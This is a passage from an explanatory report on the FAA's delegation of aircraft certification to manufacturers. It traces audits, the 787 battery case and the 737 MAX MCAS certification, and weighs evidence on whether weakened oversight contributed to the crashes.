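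Representative Peter DeFazio, who had requested GAO's 2004 audit, asked for another review a decade later. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015) covers six ODA companies, including Boeing, and the FAA offices that oversaw them. The auditors finished their work in August 2015, while the FAA and Boeing were certifying the 737 MAX.

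The auditors found that much of the FAA's checking was trivial or had not been done. About half of the 123 problems that FAA teams had identified in audits of five companies were minor, such as a company's use of its marketing name on a technical document. The FAA and one company spent over a year deciding what to do about informal notes left in a project folder. Of 159 FAA engineers and inspectors, 70 had not completed their minimum number of inspections for the year. One inspector, who was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing staff who acted for the FAA, had reviewed the work of 9 of them. The auditors' statistician said an adequate sample would have been almost 60. At suppliers, FAA staff had reviewed 16 of the 411 people who acted for the agency, and none of the 101 who worked abroad.

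Four of the companies' own audits recorded employees' concerns about undue pressure. The companies had to send these audits to the FAA, but its offices differed in how thoroughly they reviewed them.

In 2015 the FAA agreed with six of the nine recommendations and partly with the other three. It promised new criteria and tools for directing its oversight toward the greatest risks by March 31, 2017, the month it certified the 737 MAX. An entry in a federal database of auditors' recommendations, *Develop and implement system-based evaluation criteria and risk-based tools* (2015), lists the recommendation for these criteria and tools as open, but does not show when the status was last updated.

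### The 787 battery

In January 2013 lithium-ion batteries failed on two Boeing 787s within days of each other. The FAA grounded the fleet, the first time a US-built airliner had been grounded since the DC-10. The 787 was the first aircraft on which auditors and unions could see delegation used to its fullest extent. It used new materials, electrical systems and batteries, and Boeing had contracted out the design of whole systems.

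PASS, NATCA and AFSCME described the battery's certification in their 2017 dissent. At the first meeting with Boeing, an FAA specialist said the battery needed a fireproof enclosure vented to the outside. Boeing disagreed because an enclosure would add weight and cost and affect the schedule. FAA engineers then wrote a special condition that barred smoke and battery fluid from entering the pressurized part of the aircraft, expecting this to force Boeing to build the enclosure. But the FAA delegated to Boeing the decision on whether the design met that condition. The AR who made the decision assumed the battery could not vent and accepted the design without an enclosure.

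This is a union account of a dispute with management. If it is right, the battery case differs from that of the 747-400's flight management system. By this account, an FAA specialist recognized the danger and proposed a remedy, but the agency then gave the decisive judgment to the company that had rejected it. More knowledgeable engineers would not have fixed this, because managers decided what to delegate. The unions say internal emails show managers pressing staff to delegate over 95 percent of the 787's findings.

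Responsibility also passed to suppliers. According to a *Seattle Times* article that the unions attached to their dissent, FAA regulators never visited the Japanese company that made the battery or Thales, the French company that designed the system around it. Thales had no experience certifying lithium-ion batteries and relied on the battery maker's expertise.

In 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, made recommendations to Boeing about overseeing suppliers and about identifying and validating the assumptions in its safety assessments. Boeing replied in March 2015 that it now reviewed new technologies in stages and had improved the battery. It added that the original protections had worked in one of the two failures, when the aircraft vented the smoke overboard and landed safely without structural damage. In June the NTSB answered that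 its recommendation on assumptions was not specific to batteries, and asked how Boeing's new process would catch faulty assumptions in general. Boeing was then developing the 737 MAX, on which its assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond proved badly wrong.

NATCA representatives met three senior FAA managers in August 2013 to argue that the agency was relying too much on delegation. The managers said some of the concerns had merit and promised a formal reply within 30 days, but according to the unions, no reply came.

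### What the percentages count

Most of the figures people quote to show how much the FAA delegated come from these reviews. The figures measure different things, so they don't form a series.

| Figure | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 70–75% | Mead | FAA staff's estimate of the certification activities they delegated in the early 1980s |
| 94% | John Newhouse (1982), quoted by The Air Current | Approval work on airliners delegated to manufacturers |
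| 95% | Mead | Certification activities on one aircraft, the 747-400, in an internal FAA study |
| More than 90% | GAO, 2004 | All FAA certification, including pilots' tests and medical examinations |
| About 90% | Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2011 | Compliance determinations for one new design at one manufacturer |
| About 90% | Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2015 | Design decisions that one manufacturer approved on all its own aircraft |
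| Over 95% | PASS, NATCA and AFSCME | Findings of compliance on the 787 |
| Over 99% | PASS, NATCA and AFSCME | Findings delegated to ODAs, from an FAA scorecard in use by 2017 |

GAO's count of about 13,600 designees for 2004 included many doctors and pilots who examined pilots, so it is weak support for the FAA's statement that year that the ODA would not dramatically increase delegation in aircraft approvals.

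*The Sporty Game*, Newhouse's 1982 book on the airliner business, puts the manufacturers' share of the approval work at 94 percent. If that is right, the share barely moved by the time of the 747-400. FAA staff, however, estimated 70 to 75 percent for about the same period as Newhouse's figure. Either one of these numbers is wrong or they count different kinds of work. The popular story of a rise from about 70 percent to 95 relies on the staff estimate, which GAO compared with a formal study of a single aircraft.

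The percentage of findings delegated could rise without the FAA doing less work. If a project needs 10,000 findings and the FAA makes 500 itself, it delegates 95 percent. If the next aircraft needs 20,000 and the FAA still makes 500, the share rises to 97.5 percent with no change in the agency's workload. Something like this was probably happening, since Boeing officials expected the 777 to require twice as many test reports and analyses as the 747-400. The percentages also give every finding equal weight, whether it concerns a sticker or a flight control system.

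The tasks that the FAA gave up are more informative than the percentages. In 1980, according to the National Academies committee, the FAA kept every analysis of system failures. On the 747-400, it delegated key analyses of ten systems that it would previously have handled itself. On the 787, it delegated the finding on a special condition for a technology that it had never certified on an airliner of this kind. On their own, these changes support the first claim, that delegation grew gradually. They also show that delegation spread from routine work to the new and critical features that the FAA was supposed to keep.

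### How many people were checking

In 2019, about 24 of the 45 staff in the FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office were engineers. Boeing had 1,500 authorized representatives, employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, or about 62 per FAA engineer in that office. By comparison, there were about 3 designees per FAA specialist in 1980 and 11 in 1992.

Only the 1980 and 1992 ratios are comparable. Both compare designees across the industry who worked on new airliner designs with the FAA engineers and test pilots responsible for those designs. The 2019 ratio divides everyone in one company's ODA, including those who approved finished aircraft at the factory, by the engineers at BASOO alone, leaving out the office's other staff and FAA specialists elsewhere. Dividing by all 45 people in the office lowers the ratio to 33. The 1980 FAA staff count also depends on the definition.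 The agency had about 370 engineers and test pilots certifying aircraft of all kinds but only 89 responsible for new airliners, and staff in the two main regional offices spent 60 to 75 percent of their time on other work.

A high ratio need not be dangerous if the agency has worked out how many people it needs, but the FAA had not done this for Boeing. In 2015 the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the FAA's computer model for estimating staff needs left out BASOO, then an office of about 40 people. The model also treated all ODAs alike, whatever their size. FAA officials said they had left Boeing out because it was large and unusual and they wanted to improve the rest of the model first. The auditors concluded that the FAA would not know whether its largest oversight office had enough staff until it added that office to the model.

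FAA managers said that they lacked the people to stay closely involved in certification. The unions PASS, NATCA and AFSCME disputed this using the agency's numbers. The Aircraft Certification Service grew by about a third, from 980 employees in 1999 to 1,298 in 2010, while the number of certification projects stayed roughly level. The unions blamed managers for putting the additional people elsewhere. They also argued that supervision had become easier because the number of designees had fallen, from 4,594 in 1999 to 3,921 in 2009. But that count excludes members of ODA units, so some designees may have moved into ODAs. The staffing figures are better evidence, and they suggest that by the 2010s the shortage was partly the result of where managers chose to put people.

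The planned reorganization went further. According to the unions, the FAA intended to cut direct involvement in projects from over 40 percent of its certification resources to under 15 percent.

As examples of what would be lost, they listed design errors that FAA engineers had caught. On the 787, Boeing had moved the inlets of the fuel pumps in the center tank. FAA engineers realized that water in the tank would run back to the inlets as the aircraft pitched up on takeoff, which could have stopped both engines. Boeing redesigned the inlets. On a tanker version of the 767, the FAA made Boeing reroute a fuel line. An engine later failed in Chicago on an older 767 with the original layout, and debris cut that line and started a large fire.

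The unions picked these examples to defend their members' work, and the examples don't show how many mistakes those members missed. But they count against the strongest version of the third claim, because some FAA engineers could still find dangerous mistakes in a new Boeing design when they looked at it closely.

### Why the warnings changed so little

The second claim, that no step caused alarm, is wrong. Reviewers told the FAA in 1980 that its staff were falling behind, in 1989 that delegation had reached its limit, and in 2011 and 2015 that it was not supervising ODAs properly. A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend, because hardly any of these reviewers wanted to stop delegating. The 1980 committee recommended that the FAA keep using DERs, GAO thought designees could let the agency concentrate on critical work, and the department's auditors called delegation essential. The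 FAA could follow that advice immediately and at no cost. Recruiting and keeping engineers who could challenge Boeing's was expensive, and the agency blamed its budget for slow progress on training. It also reported that it could not attract enough qualified specialists.

The safety record made the problem look less urgent. Nobody could identify a series of crashes that better oversight of designees would have prevented, and even the unions called their own period the safest in US aviation history. They used this to argue for leaving the system alone, but it equally supported the argument that delegation had increased without harming safety and could increase further.

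The recommendations were often easy to satisfy on paper. In 1993, GAO asked the FAA to examine whether it needed more specialists. The FAA completed the examination, and GAO closed the recommendation although the agency had hired only two more specialists. Later audits' requests for guidance, databases and training courses had the same weakness, since an agency can produce all of these without its engineers understanding a flight control system any better.

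The critics also disagreed about the remedy. The unions wanted FAA engineers to stay involved in individual projects. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General criticized the FAA in 2015 for checking too few people, but it also thought the agency was moving too slowly from reviewing individual projects to assessing companies' systems, a change manufacturers had requested for years. In its report, the office assumed that the FAA would use the time it saved to examine new and risky designs more closely. But the FAA lacked the tools to identify those designs, so the change mainly reduced its involvement.

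Congress heard more about delays than about audits or staff counts. Its 2012 act led to a joint FAA and industry committee, which recommended further delegation and predicted that the number of certification projects would grow. According to the unions PASS, NATCA and AFSCME, the committee based its forecast on manufacturers' marketing projections, although the number of projects had been stable for nine years. The committee's only FAA representative was the manager of the directorate responsible for airliners, and it included no FAA technical specialists. FAA staff gave the committee data showing that other parts of their workload were not growing either, but the committee left the data out of its report.

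## How the 737 MAX was certified

Auditors had found that the FAA checked too little of its designees' work, but they could rarely say which flaws got through as a result. With the 737 MAX, investigators could look for those flaws in the records of a single project. The Joint Authorities Technical Review spent two weeks on the certification documents that Boeing held. For *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure collected about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen interviews. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020) compiled a detailed timeline of the project and left its recommendations for a second report in 2021.

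### Why the MAX had MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was bringing out a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737. The 737 sits low because Boeing designed it in the 1960s, when passengers usually boarded by stairs and ground crews often loaded luggage by hand. On the 737 Next Generation, the engines cleared the ground by 17 inches, compared with at least 28 on the 787. Boeing made room for the new engines by mounting them farther forward and higher.

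The new position changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack. If the nose was already high and the pilots added thrust, the engines pitched it up further, which could lead to a stall, a loss of lift from the wings. In one required test maneuver, a high-speed turn at a high angle of attack, pilots pulling back on the control column felt the resistance slacken, although FAA rules require a smooth transition. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings but found that they did not solve the problem, so it used software instead.

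MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise and lower the nose mainly with the elevators, which are hinged panels at the back of the stabilizer, but the stabilizer can overpower them if it moves far enough. The system worked like this:

1. The flight control computer read the angle of attack from a sensor on the side of the nose. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.
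2. If the reading was too high while the wing flaps were up, the computer moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, which pushed the nose down.
3. If the pilots used their electric trim switches to move the stabilizer back, MCAS reset.
4. If the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS activated again.

In its review, the FAA identified the reset as the source of the repeated commands. With a working sensor, MCAS would seldom repeat a command, because lowering the nose would bring the reading down, but a broken sensor could keep showing a high angle however far the nose dropped. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on Lion Air Flight 610, and four times in about six minutes on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302.

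The Lion Air aircraft had survived the same fault a day earlier, on its first flight after a mechanic replaced the sensor with a refurbished one. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about them. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that an ordinary crew would cope with the fault without a third pilot.

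### The 2016 redesign

Boeing originally intended MCAS for high speeds only. During flight testing, Boeing found that the MAX also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to cover this. Control surfaces have less effect at lower speeds, so MCAS had to move the stabilizer further. On March 30, 2016, the general manager of the MAX program and its chief project engineer approved the redesign.

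According to the House committee's staff, Boeing did not then repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts of the system failed. The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the staff that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the program's engineers.

Boeing's safety analysis did not rate the risks of MCAS as catastrophic, so the company's engineers designed the system to use one sensor, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020). A catastrophic rating would have made a single sensor much harder to defend, since airliner designers are supposed to ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

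Boeing instead rated an MCAS failure as "hazardous", one level lower. Such a failure may occur no more than about once in ten million flight hours, a probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing reached this figure by counting the chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope, the range of speeds and maneuvers it can fly. Boeing put that chance at one in a thousand, or 10⁻³. The calculation was then:

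10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

This allowed the system itself to fail once in 10,000 hours, a thousand times as often as without the extra factor. The panel said that the approach was not standard and that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests. The factor also made MCAS seem safer than it was, because a bad sensor could activate the system in an ordinary climb, as happened in both crashes.

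### What the FAA knew and who held the approvals

Insurance Journal (2020) and The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* describe the inspector general's timeline. The table combines their accounts and AIN's with the House staff's account of events inside Boeing.

| Date | Boeing | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | Introduces the MAX to the FAA in 482 slides, with two lines of text on MCAS | Hears of MCAS as a minor change that works only at higher speeds |
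| November 2012 | Sees a test pilot take more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator | Does not learn of the result |
| Late 2013 | Holds 28 of 87 certification plans | Keeps the other 59 |
| March 30, 2016 | Approves the more powerful MCAS and, hours later, asks to take MCAS out of the pilots' operations manual | Agrees to the removal without knowing of the redesign |
| Final months of certification | Flies the redesigned aircraft with FAA test pilots | Test pilots know of the redesign, but key certification engineers do not |
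| November 2016 | Holds 79 of 91 plans; submits a formal risk assessment related to MCAS | Keeps 12 plans |
| January 2017 | Submits a further risk assessment | Receives it two months before certification |
| March 2017 | Holds all 91 plans | Issues the amended type certificate on March 8 |
| January 2019 | Has had one MAX crash | Begins its own first detailed analysis of MCAS |

The share of certification plans delegated to Boeing rose from about a third to 87 percent in three years, and then to 100 percent. Each plan covers a whole area of the design, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier percentages of findings. They also don't show how much of each plan FAA staff had reviewed before delegating it. By late 2016 the FAA could reasonably have been delegating the paperwork for designs it had already examined.

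The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA first retained the safety documents covering MCAS and later delegated them to Boeing. By then, MCAS had been made more powerful. According to The Columbian, the FAA engineer who reviewed the system safety assessment recommended approving Boeing's request for delegation, and told the inspector general that he had not known about the increase in power.

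The FAA official who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual was in the same position. Boeing had told the FAA that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". This fairly described the original design, but Boeing had just extended the system to low speeds when it asked for the removal. The House staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions. Because of the removal, pilots did not know MCAS existed, and the FAA board responsible for training requirements could not judge whether they needed to know.

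Boeing sent the FAA its formal risk assessments more than four years into the project. FAA managers told the inspector general that it wasn't unusual for manufacturers to finish such documents this late. The National Academies committee had criticized this practice in 1980.

The FAA did not receive some of Boeing's safety analyses. In 2016 Boeing revised its hazard assessment for the more powerful MCAS and concluded that an unwanted activation would be catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to react. It assumed that pilots would need only four seconds, and did not submit the revision. Boeing also did not share a separate analysis that identified the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic but extremely unlikely. It considered this an internal document that the FAA did not require.

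### What Boeing's authorized representatives knew

The House committee's staff documented four cases on the MAX in which ARs, the Boeing employees acting for the FAA, knew something important but apparently did not tell the agency.

The earliest concerned a simulator test in November 2012. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". At least four ARs knew of this. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents on MCAS requirements between 2015 and 2018. The company told the committee that it had no record of giving these documents to the FAA and that no rule required it to. One pilot's response in one session does not establish how long airline crews would take, but it contradicted the assumption behind Boeing's safety case. An FAA engineer who knew of it would have had good reason to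 ask for more tests.

In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to decide how to describe MCAS. According to an entry in the company's tracking database, the problem was cost, because every "new buzzword" meant changes to manuals and training. The entry included a suggestion to drop the name. According to the minutes, presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep using the name internally but to describe MCAS externally as an addition to speed trim, an existing 737 function that also moves the stabilizer automatically. They asked an AR whether this was acceptable, and the AR agreed. The House staff found no evidence that the AR told the FAA.

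Boeing replied in a September 2020 letter to the committee that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS over many years, by name and as a "new" system. It also said that the 2013 discussion ended with a decision to keep the name. The House staff answered that Boeing had left out the other half of the decision, about what to say outside the company. They conceded that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system and that Boeing had not hidden its existence.

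Boeing's reply makes a convincing case that the FAA had heard of MCAS, but it does not explain why the minutes listed avoiding regulatory work as a reason for the description. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought Boeing should have pointed out MCAS to FAA technical staff as new, because the MAX version differed in important ways from an earlier one on a 767 tanker. The panel also found that those staff could not have learned from the certification documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer.

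In a third case, an AR did raise the right questions. In December 2015, the AR asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS had counteracted the pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft, an AR raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. Colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, discounted these concerns, and the AR did not take them to the FAA. Another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning with the stabilizer far out of position, as happened to the Lion Air pilots two years later.

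The last case began after the FAA had certified the MAX. The aircraft was supposed to have an AOA Disagree alert, which warns pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors give different readings. In August 2017 Boeing found that the software had tied the alert to an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. An AR agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, when Boeing planned to release a larger version of the MAX. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and by the time of the Lion Air crash it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

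The FAA held that the MAX did not need the alert to meet safety regulations, but that the alert had to work once it was part of the approved design. The alert could not have affected the certification decision and would not have stopped MCAS, but it might have pointed Lion Air's mechanics to the new sensor after the first bad flight.

The House staff acknowledged that some of these cases broke no FAA rule, which makes them more useful as evidence about the system. ARs were formally responsible for judging whether a design complied with the regulations, and it was unclear whether they had to escalate a concern that colleagues had already answered. In its procedures, Boeing also told ARs to settle questions inside the company first. However, the cases do not show that the older arrangement would have worked better. A company DER also worked for Boeing and might have accepted the same test pilots'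 reassurances, but would have had an FAA contact to call.

### Would FAA engineers have caught the flaw?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review provides the strongest support for the fourth claim, that weakened oversight contributed to the crashes. The panel believed the FAA's technical staff would likely have required an issue paper if they had been fully aware of how MCAS worked. MCAS used the stabilizer to change how the control column felt to the pilot, a new use that the regulations did not anticipate. The panel thought an issue paper would likely have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

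The people who made this judgment already knew how the aircraft had crashed, but they based it on a specific step in the FAA's own process. They also thought that MCAS and related functions might count as a stall identification system, depending on how the MAX behaved near a stall without software. FAA guidance did not accept such a system if a single failure could trigger it, so the single-sensor design might not have met the guidance. An FAA engineer who asked in 2016 whether these functions counted as a stall identification system might have forced Boeing to use both sensors.

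The panel's argument depends on FAA staff being "fully aware". FAA test pilots knew that MCAS had been made more powerful and did not stop the program. They probably did not know about the other half of the problem, its dependence on one sensor, which was part of a different group's work. The panel found that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups in fragments, so nobody could easily understand the whole system. An FAA team that kept responsibility for the whole system from start to finish would have had a better chance of putting the fragments together.

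An independent reviewer would still have needed better documents. In a draft review after the Lion Air crash, FAA staff concluded that such a reviewer could not have understood the full system from Boeing's safety assessment alone. Teal, Boeing's chief project engineer, testified that he approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, so an FAA engineer reading the file could have missed it too.

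A discovery by FAA engineers would not necessarily have settled the matter either. Some of them did find a hazard in the MAX's rudder cable. If an engine breaks apart, fragments can cut such a cable, and FAA rules require manufacturers to minimize this danger. The agency had told Boeing in 1997 that the design would need another look if a later 737 had new engines. In 2016 FAA managers proposed letting Boeing show compliance without changing the design. At least six FAA specialists refused to agree, which triggered a formal safety review.

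In January 2017 a panel of FAA engineers and managers found that the proposal did not meet the minimum level of safety required by the regulations. An FAA oversight board agreed with the panel. The responsible manager replied that the agency had followed its rules and procedures, and closed the issue. According to the House staff, FAA management had overruled at least 18 officials, including 13 technical experts. The agency certified the aircraft in March 2017.

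The rudder cable played no part in the crashes, but the FAA's handling of it suggests that the agency might not have acted on every problem its engineers found. Changes to MCAS would probably have been easier for the engineers to win. Boeing could have made the software compare two sensors and limit repeated activations without rebuilding part of the aircraft, so FAA managers would have had less reason to side with Boeing.

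### The inspector general's finding

In its 2021 report, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process for the MAX. A few months earlier, the House committee's staff had called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and said that excessive delegation had eroded the agency's ability to oversee Boeing.

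The inspector general's and the House staff's findings are closer than they sound, because both found fault with how aircraft were certified. The inspector general identified weaknesses in the process that had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and Boeing's ODA did not ensure that the people acting for the FAA were independent enough. The House staff noted that both Boeing and the FAA considered the certification compliant with the regulations. They took this as proof that the regulations were inadequate, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice.

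The House report and the inspector general's differ mainly over blame. One party's staff wrote the House report, partly to support legislation. Its evidence is mostly Boeing's own emails and minutes, which are hard to dismiss, but the staff chose which ones to emphasize. The inspector general had less reason to favor either side, although the Senate Commerce Committee's staff reported that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the office's review of the crashes. If they did, the inspector general's finding that everyone had followed the process deserves a little less trust.

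The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed with part of that finding, concluding that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules in deciding that the MAX could have an amended certificate. But it also found that Boeing had not kept its certification documents up to date as MCAS changed, and that nobody had adequately rechecked the assumptions behind them.

For the fourth claim, it is in some ways worse that people followed the process than if they had broken it, because the FAA could have dealt with a breach by enforcing its rules. FAA staff delegated the MCAS documents through the normal channel, and ARs kept their concerns inside the company without clearly violating any rules. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) dates the failures that led the FAA to miss the flaws to 2015 and 2016, around the time the agency promised auditors better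 tools for finding risks.

### Other causes

The FAA certified the MAX by amending the 737's existing certificate. The rules for changed aircraft required Boeing and the FAA to examine what was new on the MAX and whatever the new parts affected. The angle-of-attack sensors fit neither category, because Boeing had carried them over from the 737 Next Generation and MCAS did not change how they worked. MCAS depended on the sensors, but the rules did not require a review of old parts that could affect a new one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended closing this gap.

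The rules also let Boeing leave out a modern crew alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. Such systems had been common on newly certified types since 1982. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that adding one to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive. The pilots on both fatal flights faced many confusing alerts, and such a system might have helped them.

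Delegation has little to do with this explanation. FAA staff applied the rules for changed aircraft themselves, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that these staff had no doubt the MAX qualified for an amended certificate. If FAA engineers had made every finding on the aircraft, they would have worked under the same limits. In 2021, the inspector general recommended updating the rule, and a federal database of auditors' recommendations still lists that recommendation as open.

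Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds came from FAA guidance. The agency told test pilots to allow one second to recognize a malfunction and three more before reacting, and manufacturers had come to treat this as a prediction of what airline pilots would do. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabilizer just over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. If the pilot took 10 seconds to react, MCAS could move it more than a degree further.

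The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance, and traced the three-second figure back to at least a 1968 document on autopilots. A test pilot knows which failure is coming and what to do about it. When NASA researchers tested airline pilots with abnormal events, the pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allowed for, even when they expected the event. No one designed tests of how crews would handle an MCAS failure, because Boeing had not identified the system as needing that kind of review.

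More FAA involvement might have done little here, because an FAA engineer would have been checking Boeing's assumption against the FAA's own number. Boeing had the best evidence against that number for this aircraft, the 2012 simulator result. Close FAA attention was not a complete safeguard during recertification either. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reactions to an MCAS failure, even though regulators worldwide were watching.

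Steven Bradbury, the Department of Transportation's general counsel, responded to the inspector general's timeline by pointing out that certification relies on "complete, candid information from manufacturers". On this view, the FAA failed because Boeing withheld information from it, and it would have failed the same way even if it had delegated nothing.

That is the most serious objection to blaming delegation, and it is partly right. Even in 1980 the FAA depended on manufacturers for nearly everything it knew about a design. But an agency that does its own reviews has chances to ask for missing information, and can, for example, refuse to make a finding until it gets an up-to-date failure analysis. When the FAA delegated the safety documents for MCAS, it gave up its most natural chance to ask. It then relied on the ARs to report problems, and several of them already had the information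 it lacked. So withheld information and delegation were not really separate causes on the MAX.

Boeing wanted pilots of the Next Generation to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. In December 2011 it signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US customer, that promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on Southwest's orders alone. Teal told the House staff that avoiding simulator training was a design objective of the program.

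This gave Boeing a reason to keep MCAS looking minor. In 2013 managers also turned down an engineer's request for another safety feature, a computed airspeed that pilots could compare with the measured one, partly because it might have led to simulator training. Program leaders kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to major milestones.

Boeing would have faced the same pressure from its contract and its competitor if FAA employees had made every finding. Such pressure explains why a manufacturer might describe a system misleadingly, and it is partly why regulators exist. On the MAX, Boeing also paid and managed the people acting for the regulator.

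The evidence supports a limited version of the fourth claim. Delegation did not create the flaw in MCAS, and the FAA might have missed it under any arrangement, given what Boeing left out and what the agency believed about pilots. But the FAA was initially responsible for the relevant safety documents and delegated them to Boeing before anyone at the agency understood the redesigned system. If it had kept them, its engineers would have had several months to find the problem and at least one standard procedure for doing so. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's "likely" may be somewhat optimistic about how they would have used that time, particularly since BASOO was short of experienced engineers.

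## Surveys and testimony from Boeing and FAA staff

In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed its ARs about "undue pressure" on the decisions they made for the agency. The survey is better evidence of how most of Boeing's roughly 1,500 ARs worked than the cases of the handful known to have kept concerns about MCAS inside the company.

### Boeing's 2016 survey

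More than 520 members of Boeing's ODA answered the survey. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 39 percent (about 200 people) perceived potential undue pressure, and 80 percent of those had encountered it more than once. Of all respondents, 29 percent (about 150) were concerned about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

The House staff say elsewhere that 39 percent had "experienced" undue pressure, which is a stronger claim than that they perceived "potential" pressure. An AR could perceive potential pressure in a manager's repeated questions about a deadline. The survey also covered ARs working on a range of airliners, as Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* points out, so it doesn't measure pressure on the MAX specifically. And if the unit was about as large in 2016 as in 2019, only a third of its members answered.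 But even if nobody else had felt any pressure, those 200 people would be more than one in eight of the people acting for the FAA at Boeing.

In their comments, respondents blamed heavy workloads, schedules and the dual role of ARs, who were often also Boeing's experts on the subject. When presenting the results, Boeing acknowledged that a conflict can occur when the same employees develop a technical proposal and then approve it.

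A whistleblower, not Boeing, gave the survey to Congress. In October 2019, when the House committee asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the 39 percent, he pointed to a different result, that 97 percent understood how to report undue pressure. That doesn't answer the question, since people can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to. Muilenburg said that Boeing faced competitive pressure every day but that it "never, never takes priority over safety". John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, said that the company trained managers in how to treat ARs, and that the FAA had audited its response to complaints and agreed with it.

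Michael Teal and general manager Keith Leverkuhn, who had run the MAX program, told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey. Both denied that undue pressure was a significant issue.

### How pressure reached the ARs

Boeing paid and supervised its ARs, but it had also paid its DERs, so pay alone can't explain why things might have become worse under the ODA.

The larger change was in engineers' contact with the FAA. DERs had a regular contact there, while ARs communicated with the agency's technical experts through Boeing managers and AR advisors, partly to reduce the number of questions those experts received. ARs also had no general duty to pass on a concern, so it might reach only their colleagues, as happened with MCAS.

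Boeing's managers sometimes treated ARs as people to win over. In June 2012 the company prepared a presentation on how to avoid fitting the MAX with a modern crew alerting system. It planned to persuade the FAA that the system would cost too much for the safety it added, and noted that it needed "buy-in" from its ARs. The ARs would therefore hear the case from their employer as part of its plan to convince the agency they represented, although FAA engineers would have heard the same case, since a manufacturer has to explain its proposals to whoever will judge them.

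Some ARs worried that the FAA could not follow what they were doing. In February 2016, one wrote in an internal email that some Boeing groups gave the agency detailed plans for getting from testing to certification, while others gave no detail. The AR had "no confidence" that the FAA understood what it was accepting and called the situation a "crisis in confidence".

A former Boeing safety engineer who had been both a DER and an AR told *The Seattle Times* that DERs knew they would "lose our livelihood" if they did not decide as the FAA would have, and that this check had disappeared under the AR system. G. Michael Collins, an FAA engineer for three decades, testified that in his early years FAA managers and DERs worked with manufacturers to fix deficient designs, but that managers later let companies build aircraft that did not meet the standards.

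These are two people's recollections of earlier jobs, in which they may have been happier. The threat to a DER's livelihood was also weaker than it sounds, because the FAA could take years to remove a designee. Still, a DER who believed the FAA might act had a reason to resist a manager.

### Attempts to stop the interference

The FAA knew about the problem before Boeing ran its survey. The FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2015) with Boeing closed 13 investigations, most of them into apparent failures to correct known problems. Boeing paid $12 million and risked another $24 million in penalties over the five-year agreement. According to the House staff, the investigations had also found ODA members representing Boeing's interests instead of the FAA's.

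In the agreement, Boeing promised that the ODA's lead administrator and deputy would not advocate for the company "in any interaction on specific compliance issues with the FAA". The agency had to negotiate this even though these two people ran the unit that acted on the FAA's behalf. The ban did not cover the managers who supervised ARs in their ordinary jobs. The lead administrator, who could keep other duties at Boeing, was responsible for preventing interference with the ARs, so the FAA was in effect relying on one Boeing executive to protect them from others.

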